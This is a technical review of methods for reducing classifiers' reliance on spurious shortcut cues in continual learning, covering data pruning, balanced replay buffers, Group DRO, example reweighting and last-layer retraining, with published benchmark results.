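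In the studio task, each cue-aligned group has 475 pictures and each cue-conflicting group has 25. Subsampling keeps 25 pictures from every group and discards the other 900. Oversampling keeps all 1,000 and shows each of the 50 conflicting pictures 19 times per pass. This balances the groups but adds no information, and the network may memorise those 50 pictures instead of learning what a carton looks like. Balancing the classes alone would achieve nothing, since each class already has 500 pictures.

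Another option is to collect counterexamples. Full balance would take 900 new photographs, but partial balance may be enough. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early dominance, s(2a − 1) > c, implies that the cue dominates early training only if the aligned share a is above (1 + c/s)/2. If the watermark is three times as strong as the shape, this threshold is two thirds, and adding 425 conflicting photographs would lower the aligned share to that level (950 of 1,425). This is a rough guide, because the condition describes an idealised network and nobody knows the two strengths in real photographs.

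The timing of the balancing matters. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a pattern from a few training examples. The experimenters deleted those examples and trained the networks for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. The gradient argument from Salman and colleagues explains why this can happen, since data that never contains a cue produces no gradient to change the cue's weight. Counterexamples, which show the cue with a different label, do produce such a gradient.

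### Pruning by difficulty

Data pruning, also called coreset selection, is the search for a small subset of the data that trains a network nearly as well as the full dataset. Many methods score each example by difficulty. One common score, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training. If the network learns the shortcut cue first, EL2N, like the loss, mainly reflects that cue, so pictures that conflict with it are scored as difficult.

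Fazla and Hashemi tested the consequences on four image datasets with known shortcut cues. They kept 10% of the training images, trained an ordinary network on them, and measured its worst-group accuracy.

| Pictures kept | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 10% by EL2N | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
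| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Group-balanced 10%, using cue labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10%, without cue labels | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Keeping only the easiest pictures removes most of the counterexamples. Keeping only the hardest ones helped on Waterbirds but failed badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, possibly because not all hard examples conflict with the cue. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) describes high-scoring examples as often noisy or difficult, and finds that keeping them does no harm when there is enough other data. That finding does not extend to a subset made up entirely of such examples.

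Fazla and Hashemi's method uses the pair of networks described earlier, one specialised in the cue and the other in what the cue leaves unexplained. It averages each network's loss on each picture over all of training, and clusters the cue network's losses to separate the pictures that fit the cue from those that don't. It keeps the pictures that don't fit, up to the size set for the subset, and fills any remaining places with pictures that do. For larger subsets, it fills these places with the pictures whose core features are easiest, and for smaller ones it samples across the range of difficulty.

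The choice of aligned images may matter as much as the number of conflicting ones. In this version of Colored MNIST, 99.5% of the training images are aligned, so even a 10% subset containing every conflicting image would be 95% aligned. The method nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%. Fazla and Hashemi cite evidence that a few examples with an easy cue and a hard core feature can make a network rely mainly on the cue, which would explain why removing them helps.

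The gain came with a drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.0% to 92.8%. Fazla and Hashemi did not test the method on a sequence of tasks. A broader study, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), compared five scores and five selection policies on ten image and text datasets. Subsets with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy, depending on the score, the policy and the subset's size. A practitioner who checks only average accuracy could therefore miss that pruning a dataset had made its shortcut problem much worse.

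### Why a random buffer copies the bias

The usual way to fill a replay buffer is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. On average, the buffer therefore has the same proportion of cue-aligned examples as the data.

Suppose a buffer with 1,024 slots has to cover eight tasks, each with 4,480 pictures, 95% of which are aligned. Each task gets 128 slots, of which about six hold conflicting pictures, roughly three from each conflicting group. By chance, one of those groups will be missing from the buffer in about 8% of tasks, and the chance of this happening in at least one of the eight is nearly even. The network also sees the same six or so conflicting pictures from each task repeatedly, so it can memorise them as exceptions. A buffer with equal groups would hold 64 conflicting pictures per task.

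Stored outputs can also preserve a cue. In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) discuss replay methods that save a heatmap with each picture and penalise later changes to it. If the network was relying on the background when it produced the heatmap, the penalty reinforces that reliance. The output scores that DER++ stores may have the same effect, because a network that recognises cartons by their watermarks will give an unmarked carton a misleading score.

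A random buffer can still help when the cue reverses. If watermarks indicate cartons in the studio and suitcases in the warehouse, both with 95% alignment, a batch drawn half from each task has no overall link between watermark and label. But if the cue persists, the buffer and the new data both reinforce the same shortcut.

### Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling

Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy for practitioners who have a cue label for every training picture. Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS) works alongside any continual learning method and adds no settings that need tuning. It gives each group the quota

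q = K / (L × C)

where K is the buffer's capacity, L the number of classes seen so far (counted separately for each task) and C the number of cue values. When a new picture arrives, BGS follows these steps:

1. If the picture's group already has q pictures in the buffer, skip it.
2. If the group has room and the buffer has a free slot, store the picture.
3. If the group has room but the buffer is full, delete a picture from the largest group and store the new one in its place.

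After the last task, BGS freezes the rest of the network and retrains only its output layers on the buffer.

With 1,024 slots, two classes per task and two cue values, the quota is 256 pictures per group after the first task. That task has only 112 pictures in each conflicting group, so BGS cannot balance the buffer yet. The quota falls to 85 by the third task and 32 by the eighth, and BGS can then fill every group.

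Lee and colleagues tested BGS on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100S, each with a random strength of colour bias. BGS stored 2,000 images, ten for each combination of class and colour. All figures below are percentages, and the bias figures are bias-flipped misclassification rates.

| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with BGS | Bias alone | Bias with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 30.4 |
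| EWC | 35.6 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 59.6 | 66.9 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| Experience replay (2,000 pictures) | 60.8 | 65.0 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| PackNet | 47.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 29.2 |

BGS improved both measures for every method, but balance may not be the only reason. Fine-tuning, EWC and learning without forgetting normally store no old pictures, so BGS also gave them 2,000 examples for repairing forgetting in the output layers. Experience replay is a fairer comparison because it already had a buffer of that size, and its bias still fell by about 8 points. Retraining the output layers on an unbalanced buffer would show how much of the improvement came from balance.

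Lee and colleagues also tested GDumb, which balances its buffer by class but not by cue and trains a new network on the buffer alone. With 2,000 pictures in the buffer, its accuracy was 41.3% and its bias 45.4%. Training from scratch on so few pictures probably explains much of the low accuracy, but the high bias fits the point that balancing classes does not balance cues.

The benefits were smaller on eight CelebA tasks with gender as the cue. With 640 stored pictures, adding BGS to experience replay reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 37.5 to 30.5 points, but also reduced average accuracy from 81.0% to 80.0%. For EWC, the gap fell from 36.3 to 32.7 points, but this result is much less certain because the standard deviations between runs were about 10 points or more.

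A later comparison by Elisha and colleagues used two other sources of bias: skin tone in medical photographs (Fitzpatrick17K) and added noise in ImageNet pictures (Split ImageNet-100C). BGS averaged 56.9% accuracy on the medical photographs and 51.4% on the ImageNet pictures. Two replay methods that preserve heatmaps scored 39–41% and 31–33%, respectively. BiasPruner, another method for reducing bias in class-incremental learning, scored 58.1% and 48.5%.

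Elisha and colleagues' own method scored highest on both datasets, at 60.5% and 64.2%. It uses a language model to list the visible parts that define each class and a segmentation model to find them in the stored pictures. The network then learns to base its answers on those parts. The method needs no cue labels, but it depends on outside models having learned what the classes look like. The comparison reports only accuracy for the bias tests, so it does not show how much each network still depended on the cue.

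### Learning without Shortcuts

In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani and colleagues introduce Learning without Shortcuts (LwS) for cases where nobody has labelled the cue. LwS uses clusters to guide learning on the current task, fills the buffer according to loss, and uses distillation to preserve the cluster predictions.

The main network learns to predict both the label and the cluster that k-means assigned to each picture at the start of the task. LwS also gives each cluster c a weight in the label loss,

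w_c = (1/N_c) × average of (label loss + γ × cluster loss)

where N_c is the number of pictures in the cluster and γ controls the influence of the cluster loss. Small clusters with high losses therefore count for more. The hope is that these include the conflicting groups, for instance a cluster of cartons without watermarks.

LwS divides the range of early label losses in the current task into bins of equal width and gives each bin the same number of buffer slots. A picture enters the buffer only if its bin has room.

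The losses given earlier for 1,000 stamped pictures at the two-weight model's first training step illustrate the effect. Dividing 128 slots equally among four bins gives each bin 32.

| Loss bin | Pictures available | Pictures stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17–0.59 | 900 ordinary | 32 ordinary |
| 0.59–1.01 | 30 hard | 30 hard |
| 1.01–1.43 | None | None |
| 1.43–1.85 | 50 conflicting and 20 mislabelled | About 23 conflicting and 9 mislabelled |

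A random buffer of 128 would contain about six conflicting pictures and three mislabelled ones. Filling it by loss nearly quadruples the useful counterexamples but also triples the wrong labels that the network will replay. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem with a method that uses changes in loss to decide how much to replay different parts of the past. The method pools the estimates of neighbouring examples to make them more reliable, then blends the result with uniform replay. It improved accuracy and retention on image tasks with noisy labels, but the experiments did not concern shortcut cues.

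During later tasks, LwS trains on the stored pictures with their labels and clusters. Like DER++, it also stores raw output scores and penalises changes to them, but its scores are for clusters instead of labels.

### Results with and without cue labels

Capitani and colleagues tested LwS on two series of eight CelebA tasks. In each task, the model had to predict whether a face had an attribute, such as glasses or a necklace, that was 95% aligned with gender. A third series, B-Camelyon, consisted of four tumour-detection tasks on tissue images, with the hospital as the cue. All methods started from the same kind of pre-trained ResNet-18, and those with a buffer had 1,024 slots. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

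| Method | B-CelebA1 | B-CelebA2 | B-Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.9 (60.1) | 8.1 (56.1) | 48.5 (85.8) |
| DER++ | 21.8 (61.3) | 18.0 (60.9) | 53.4 (82.6) |
| ClusterFix with a random buffer | 17.8 (61.6) | 19.8 (62.6) | 55.9 (86.5) |
| BGS, using cue labels | 55.7 (74.6) | 56.6 (76.5) | 77.6 (91.9) |
| LwS | 58.8 (71.4) | 50.9 (70.7) | 80.4 (92.5) |

Networks trained with DER++ were wrong about 80% of the time on the worst groups in CelebA, compared with 50% for guessing, as one would expect if they mostly answered by gender. LwS removed most of this systematic error, but its worst-group accuracy on the CelebA tasks was still close to guessing.

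The 3-point lead of LwS over BGS on B-CelebA1 is weak evidence that LwS is better. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.9 points, and BGS had the higher average accuracy. On B-CelebA2, BGS led on both measures. LwS therefore did not consistently beat BGS, but it came close even though BGS had the cue labels.

LwS takes its clustering idea from ClusterFix, which reduces bias within a single dataset. With a randomly filled replay buffer added, ClusterFix reached worst-group accuracies similar to those of DER++. This suggests that reducing bias in the current task is not enough if the buffer replays biased samples from earlier tasks.

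Capitani and colleagues' ablation, which changed one part of LwS at a time, supports this. Replacing the loss-based buffer with a random one removed most of the benefit, as these worst-group accuracies show.

| Slots | B-CelebA1: random | B-CelebA1: by loss | B-CelebA2: random | B-CelebA2: by loss | B-Camelyon: random | B-Camelyon: by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.1 | 36.3 | 18.7 | 51.6 | 41.4 | 79.4 |
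| 512 | 18.5 | 52.1 | 19.4 | 48.5 | 36.8 | 79.6 |
| 1,024 | 17.9 | 57.0 | 20.5 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 80.4 |

On the CelebA tasks, making a random buffer four times larger raised worst-group accuracy by less than 4 points. Switching to a loss-based buffer of 1,024 raised it by 33 to 39 points. With a random buffer of 1,024 on B-CelebA1, LwS did no better than DER++, even though it still used its clusters, weights and distillation.

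The other parts made smaller differences. Fixing all the cluster weights at 1 lowered worst-group accuracy on B-CelebA1 from 58.8% to 52.8%, and leaving the cluster loss out of the weights (γ = 0) gave 47.6%. Distillation added 1 to 3 points on the three series. Using 32 bins instead of four lowered worst-group accuracy on B-CelebA1 from 61.6% to 50.4%, perhaps because each bin then had only four slots per task. Published scores for LwS with 1,024 slots on this series range from 57.0% to 61.6%, so effects of 2 or 3 points are uncertain.

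Capitani and colleagues also varied the alignment from 70% to 90%. As alignment rose, accuracy fell for DER++ and even for joint training on all the tasks, but it fell much less for LwS. Unlimited access to old data therefore does not protect a network if the data are biased throughout.

### What replay makes a network learn

Theory helps to explain why storing more data is not always enough. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a network that replays every old example. Each picture in their model has two parts, one with a feature that determines the label and one with random noise. The network can lower its training loss by learning the feature or by memorising the noise. Which of these prevails for task k depends largely on the accumulated signal

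Sₖ = Σₚ αₚ³ Aₚₖ

compared with the strength of the noise. Here αₚ is the strength of task p's feature, and Aₚₖ measures how much that feature overlaps with task k's. The cube comes from the particular network they study, and it means that a feature twice as strong contributes eight times as much.

The network can forget a task despite replaying all its examples if the accumulated signal is too weak. It can also recover a task it first learned badly if later tasks add enough related signal. Early tasks influence the outcome more because the network trains on their data in more stages. In the condition for failing to learn task k, the contribution of task p is multiplied by 1 − (p − 1)/k, the share of the first k stages that include its data. For three tasks, the factors are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

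Ding and colleagues conclude that putting tasks with stronger features first can help. In a simulation with three moderately related tasks, the weakest task's feature eventually outweighed the memorised noise when the strongest task came first, but not when the order was reversed. With nearly unrelated tasks, the order made little difference. In another simulation, the network learned the first of several nearly unrelated tasks and then forgot it, even with full replay.

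Their model contains no shortcut cue, so applying it to cues is an extrapolation, but the formula does not require the feature to define the class. A watermark that predicts the label in several tasks would be a strong feature with almost complete overlap, and replay would accumulate its signal in the same way. If so, putting the task with the strongest signal first could be harmful when that signal is a cue. Practitioners would need to check what makes a task easy before using that to order the tasks.

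Another problem is that real buffers hold only part of the old data. *Drift and Dependence* (2026) shows that a finite sample is a biased stand-in for the full dataset even when the sampling is random. The network fits its features to the particular examples in the buffer, so a difference between the buffer and the full dataset that is negligible in the pictures themselves can grow through the layers. Equal group sizes therefore do not guarantee that the 32 stored pictures represent their group well.

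### Labels, storage and missing counterexamples

The main drawback of BGS is that every training picture needs a cue label, because BGS has to find the rare conflicting pictures before it can store them in the buffer. At five seconds a picture, labelling eight tasks of 4,480 pictures each would take about 50 hours. Lee and colleagues could not run BGS on Split ImageNet-100 because the training pictures had no watermark labels.

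The problem gets harder when there are several cues. With two classes and one two-valued cue, each task has four groups, so 128 buffer slots can hold 32 pictures from each. With five such cues, there are 64 groups and room for only two pictures from each, even if all the combinations occur in the data.

Li and colleagues describe replay as a trade-off between memory, privacy risk and learning. Memory is often manageable, because 1,024 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed. Privacy can be a greater obstacle, particularly for methods such as learning without forgetting, which otherwise need no stored pictures. Balancing also spreads the privacy risk unevenly. If a task has 2,128 pictures in each aligned group and 112 in each conflicting group, storing 32 from each group keeps 1.5% of the common pictures and 29% of the rare ones. In a dataset of faces,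 people in the rare groups would be 19 times as likely to have their picture kept, and BGS would also store their group label.

All these methods depend on having counterexamples. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods for reducing reliance on cues struggle when counterexamples are very scarce. If a task has none, subsampling to equal groups leaves no data, oversampling has nothing to repeat, and loss bins can only separate easy aligned pictures from hard ones. BGS leaves the conflicting groups empty and balances only the classes, which is consistent with its score of about 50% on ConCon's cue-free pictures. The practitioner must then find or create pictures that break the link between cue and label.

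## Reweighting examples and retraining the last layer

A practitioner can also change how much each example counts in the loss without changing the dataset. However, the effect of these example weights can fade in a network large enough to fit every training example. A practitioner can instead train the network normally and then train a new last layer while keeping the rest fixed, which works if the earlier layers have learned the core feature.

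### Inverse-frequency weights

The simplest scheme weights each group g by the inverse of its share of the data, p_g:

w_g = 1/p_g

In the studio task, each aligned group makes up 47.5% of the pictures and gets a weight of about 2.1. Each conflicting group makes up 2.5% and gets a weight of 40, so a conflicting picture counts 19 times as much as an aligned one. All four groups then contribute equally to the loss, and the watermark no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

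Unequal weights make the loss a noisier guide for training. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate the average loss about as precisely:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

With a weight of 1 for each of the 950 aligned pictures and 19 for each of the 50 conflicting ones, the effective sample size is 1,900² / 19,000 = 190. It is far below 1,000 because the 50 conflicting pictures carry half of the total weight. If the loss varies equally within every group, the standard error of its average is about 2.3 times what it would be with equal weights. Reweighting still makes better use of the studio pictures than subsampling, which would leave only 100 pictures. At 99% alignment, the effective sample size under reweighting falls to about 40.

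The noise also affects individual training steps. A random batch of 32 pictures contains 1.6 conflicting ones on average, and about 19% of batches contain none, so these pictures have no effect on some updates and dominate others. Drawing pictures from each group equally often gives the same weights on average and makes the batches more even, but like oversampling, it adds no new conflicting pictures.

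### Group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on the size of a group, not on how well the network classifies it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks with an algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group:

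1. Start with equal weights that sum to 1.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Update the network to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g, and return to step 2.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on both aligned groups and 2.2 on both conflicting groups, and η is 0.5. After one round, the weight of each conflicting group rises from 25% to about 37%, and that of each aligned group falls to about 13%. If the conflicting groups later have the lower loss, the weights shift back.

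Group DRO's advantage over fixed weights was largest on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which negation words are a cue. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with inverse-frequency weighting and 77.7% with Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. They also prove that some fixed set of weights can match Group DRO when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but give a counterexample for non-convex losses, which deep networks have.

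Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. Sagawa and colleagues partly address the overfitting by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter. This gives more weight to small groups, where good training results are less likely to carry over to new images. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

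### Why the weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, while networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds agreed on 78%.

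The logistic loss helps to explain this. For a correctly classified example with a large margin m, the loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ, and multiplying it by 19 gives

19e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 2.94)

A weight of 19 therefore has about the same effect as reducing the example's margin by 2.94. This matters when margins are around 4, but hardly at all when they are around 100. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing. For a linear model, the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on the positions of the examples, so reweighting them does not move it.

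Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored some of the effect of the example weights, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the strength of an L2 penalty is an odd way to control how much the example weights matter, because nobody knows which strength would produce the intended effect.

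They weighted classes in experiments without a shortcut cue, but Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem when cues were present. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and then for Group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the network fits the data | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
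| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so Group DRO had little loss to redistribute. It still helped on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA and hardly at all on MultiNLI. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every training example, and the weights then influence which ones it gets wrong. Both lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, so neither is a remedy on its own. The strong penalty also gave no benefit on MultiNLI.

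Later work supports this account. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally derive the fading from how gradient descent increases margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the weights can still affect how well the network generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated parts of Byrd and Lipton's work on artificial data and CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusion. The replication was modest and did not test cues or sequences of tasks.

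### Weights inferred from errors

If nobody has labelled the cue, a network's mistakes can help identify which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one network briefly and lists the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network, counting each listed example λ times. If the list contained exactly the 50 conflicting studio pictures, λ = 19 would reproduce the inverse-frequency weights.

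Real lists also contain hard and mislabelled examples. In the earlier example of 1,000 stamped pictures, the two-weight model misclassifies 100 after one training step: 50 conflicting, 30 hard and 20 mislabelled. Setting λ to 19 would raise the mislabelled pictures' share of the total weight from 2% to about 14%. A network that trains for too long in the first stage may fit every example and leave the list empty.

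Across four datasets, JTT improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues still needed a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and the length of the first stage, so JTT reduces the labelling work but does not eliminate it.

Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), trains two networks at the same time. The first deliberately specialises in easy examples by minimising

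(1 − pᵏ)/k

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and k is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by pᵏ. With k = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

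If the second network has a loss of 0.5 on every picture, and the first has a loss of 0.1 on aligned pictures and 3 on conflicting ones, LfF gives aligned pictures a weight of 0.17 and conflicting ones a weight of 0.86. A mislabelled picture with a loss of 3 in both networks gets a weight of 0.5, so LfF can partly distinguish wrong labels from useful counterexamples, provided the second network has not memorised the wrong labels.

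Nam and colleagues tested LfF on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. At 95% alignment, LfF raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 77.6% to 85.4%, while Group DRO, which used the cue labels, reached 84.5%. At 99.5% alignment, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, and Group DRO reached 59.7%. However, Liu and colleagues report that JTT generally did better than LfF in their own comparisons.

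LfF depends on the cue being easier to learn than the core feature. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the colour and the digit was the cue, a cue that matched the label in 99% of examples did almost no harm. If a network has already learned to detect the core feature well on earlier tasks, the cue may no longer be easier to learn, and the network's errors may provide little information about the cue. Nobody appears to have tested either method on a sequence of tasks.

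### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The last layer of a classifier combines the features from the layers below into a score for each class. If those features include both the watermark and the shape of a carton, changing the last layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

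1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal groups, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the third step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut cue is a mention of a demographic group.

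| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 (95.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

DFR came close to or exceeded Group DRO on all four datasets, using group labels only for the validation set. Training the last layer takes minutes, even on a large image dataset.

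The balanced examples should be ones the network has not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training examples worked much less well. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted those examples, so their features make the classes look easier to separate than they are. Nguyen's method, which also does well, trains the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on the other.

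BGS, the balanced-buffer method of Lee and colleagues, takes its final step from DFR but retrains on stored training pictures, so it may miss some of DFR's benefit. Setting conflicting pictures aside for the final step would avoid this, but the studio task has only 50 of them, and any set aside couldn't be used to train the rest of the network.

### Group DRO on a sequence of tasks

Lee and colleagues added Group DRO to the best penalty-based continual learning method for each dataset. They measured bias on CelebA by the accuracy gap between men and women (DCA), and on Split CIFAR-100S by the bias-flipped misclassification rate. Standard deviations are in brackets.

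| Method | Average accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| EWC on CelebA | 80.2 (1.4) | 36.3 (9.8) |
| EWC with Group DRO | 75.3 (3.6) | 21.8 (4.0) |
| LwF on Split CIFAR-100S | 59.6 (2.0) | 28.0 (2.4) |
| LwF with Group DRO | 59.4 (1.4) | 23.4 (2.7) |

On CelebA, Group DRO reduced the gap by 14.5 points but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Adding BGS to EWC reduced the gap much less, but lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. On Split CIFAR-100S, BGS did better than Group DRO on both measures. However, Group DRO needs no stored images, so it can still be used where privacy rules forbid a buffer.

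Tuning may explain the weak result on CIFAR. Lee and colleagues searched for the step size η between 10⁻⁸ and 100. The smallest values barely move the group weights from their equal starting values, while the largest can shift almost all the weight to one group in a single update. They chose η from the results on the first three tasks and kept it for the other seven, because a practitioner cannot tune a method on tasks that have not arrived.

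The first three tasks may not resemble the later ones. Each task had a random bias level from 0 to 6. If all seven levels are equally likely, there is a 36% chance that none of the first three tasks has either of the two highest levels (skews of 88% and 99%). Retuning on every task would require a new validation set with cue labels each time, and it still wouldn't measure how the chosen setting affects later tasks.

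Another possible explanation is that the effect of the group weights faded during training. Lee and colleagues trained for a fixed 70 passes on each CIFAR task, and the weights would have had little effect if the network fitted nearly all the training images. Training accuracy for each group would help to decide between the two explanations.

Postponing the correction can reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on an unbiased task and then a biased one, and only afterwards retrained it with Group DRO to remove the bias. This reduced the bias on the second task, but accuracy on the first dropped considerably. Group DRO optimizes for the worst-performing group in its training data, which no longer included the first task.

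### Do core features survive?

Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence that a network can learn a core feature without relying on it. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have started with good bird detectors.

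A harder test used networks without pre-training, on pictures with a digit in the top half and a more complex image in the bottom half. When the digit, which was the cue, agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost perfectly. At 100% agreement, this still worked when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. DFR can therefore fail when the cue has no exceptions and is much simpler than the core feature.

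Retraining the last layer can also fail when the features mix shape and stamp. Suppose the layer below the output has a single feature, shape + 3 × stamp, where both parts are +1 for an ordinary carton. The feature is 4 for that carton and −2 for a carton with the wrong stamp, so no single weight classifies both correctly. If a second feature responds to the stamp alone, the last layer can subtract three times that feature and recover the shape. Mixed features may also explain why a new last layer alone did not remove the dependence on the yellow square in Salman and colleagues' experiment.

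In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) similarly found that DFR could improve worst-group accuracy on medical data, but the network remained susceptible to spurious cues. Higher worst-group accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network no longer relies on them.

In sequential training, old features also have to remain usable after the network learns later tasks. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, while deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features. One experiment split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, replayed 5% of the old images, and narrowed the last set of features to ten.

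| Setting | Shallow forgetting (points) | Deep forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

In the class-incremental setting, a better last layer could have recovered about half of the loss, but the features had still deteriorated in all three settings. In the main experiments, which did not narrow the features, small buffers prevented most deep forgetting, while shallow forgetting persisted until the buffer was much larger. Pre-trained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

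These results are less encouraging for a method like BGS than they appear, because Lanzillotta and colleagues trained their new classifier on the full old dataset, which a practitioner no longer has. During training, the features of the few stored pictures gather tightly around their class averages, so many different boundaries separate them perfectly. If a class has 25 stored pictures, for instance, they can vary in at most 24 directions around their average, even if the network has hundreds of features. Most of the boundaries that separate the stored pictures fit the rest of the old data poorly, and balancing the groups does not solve this problem.

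Without replay, the features themselves are at risk. Soon after a new task begins, old classes produce almost no response in the directions that separate the current classes, much like classes the network has never seen. What remains lies in other directions, where weight decay (which has the same effect here as an L2 penalty) gradually erases it. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' analysis, once the training loss has vanished, the average response to an old class shrinks at every step by a factor of

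1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

Their CIFAR-100 settings were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and about 15,600 steps per task. With these settings, 86% of the response would remain after one task, compared with only 21% if weight decay were ten times as high. These estimates are rough because weight decay also limits the growth of the features for new classes, which helps keep the old ones distinguishable. But they suggest that the strong L2 penalty that makes Group DRO effective on one task could damage old features in a sequence of tasks. Early stopping avoids the extra penalty but leaves less time to learn the new task.

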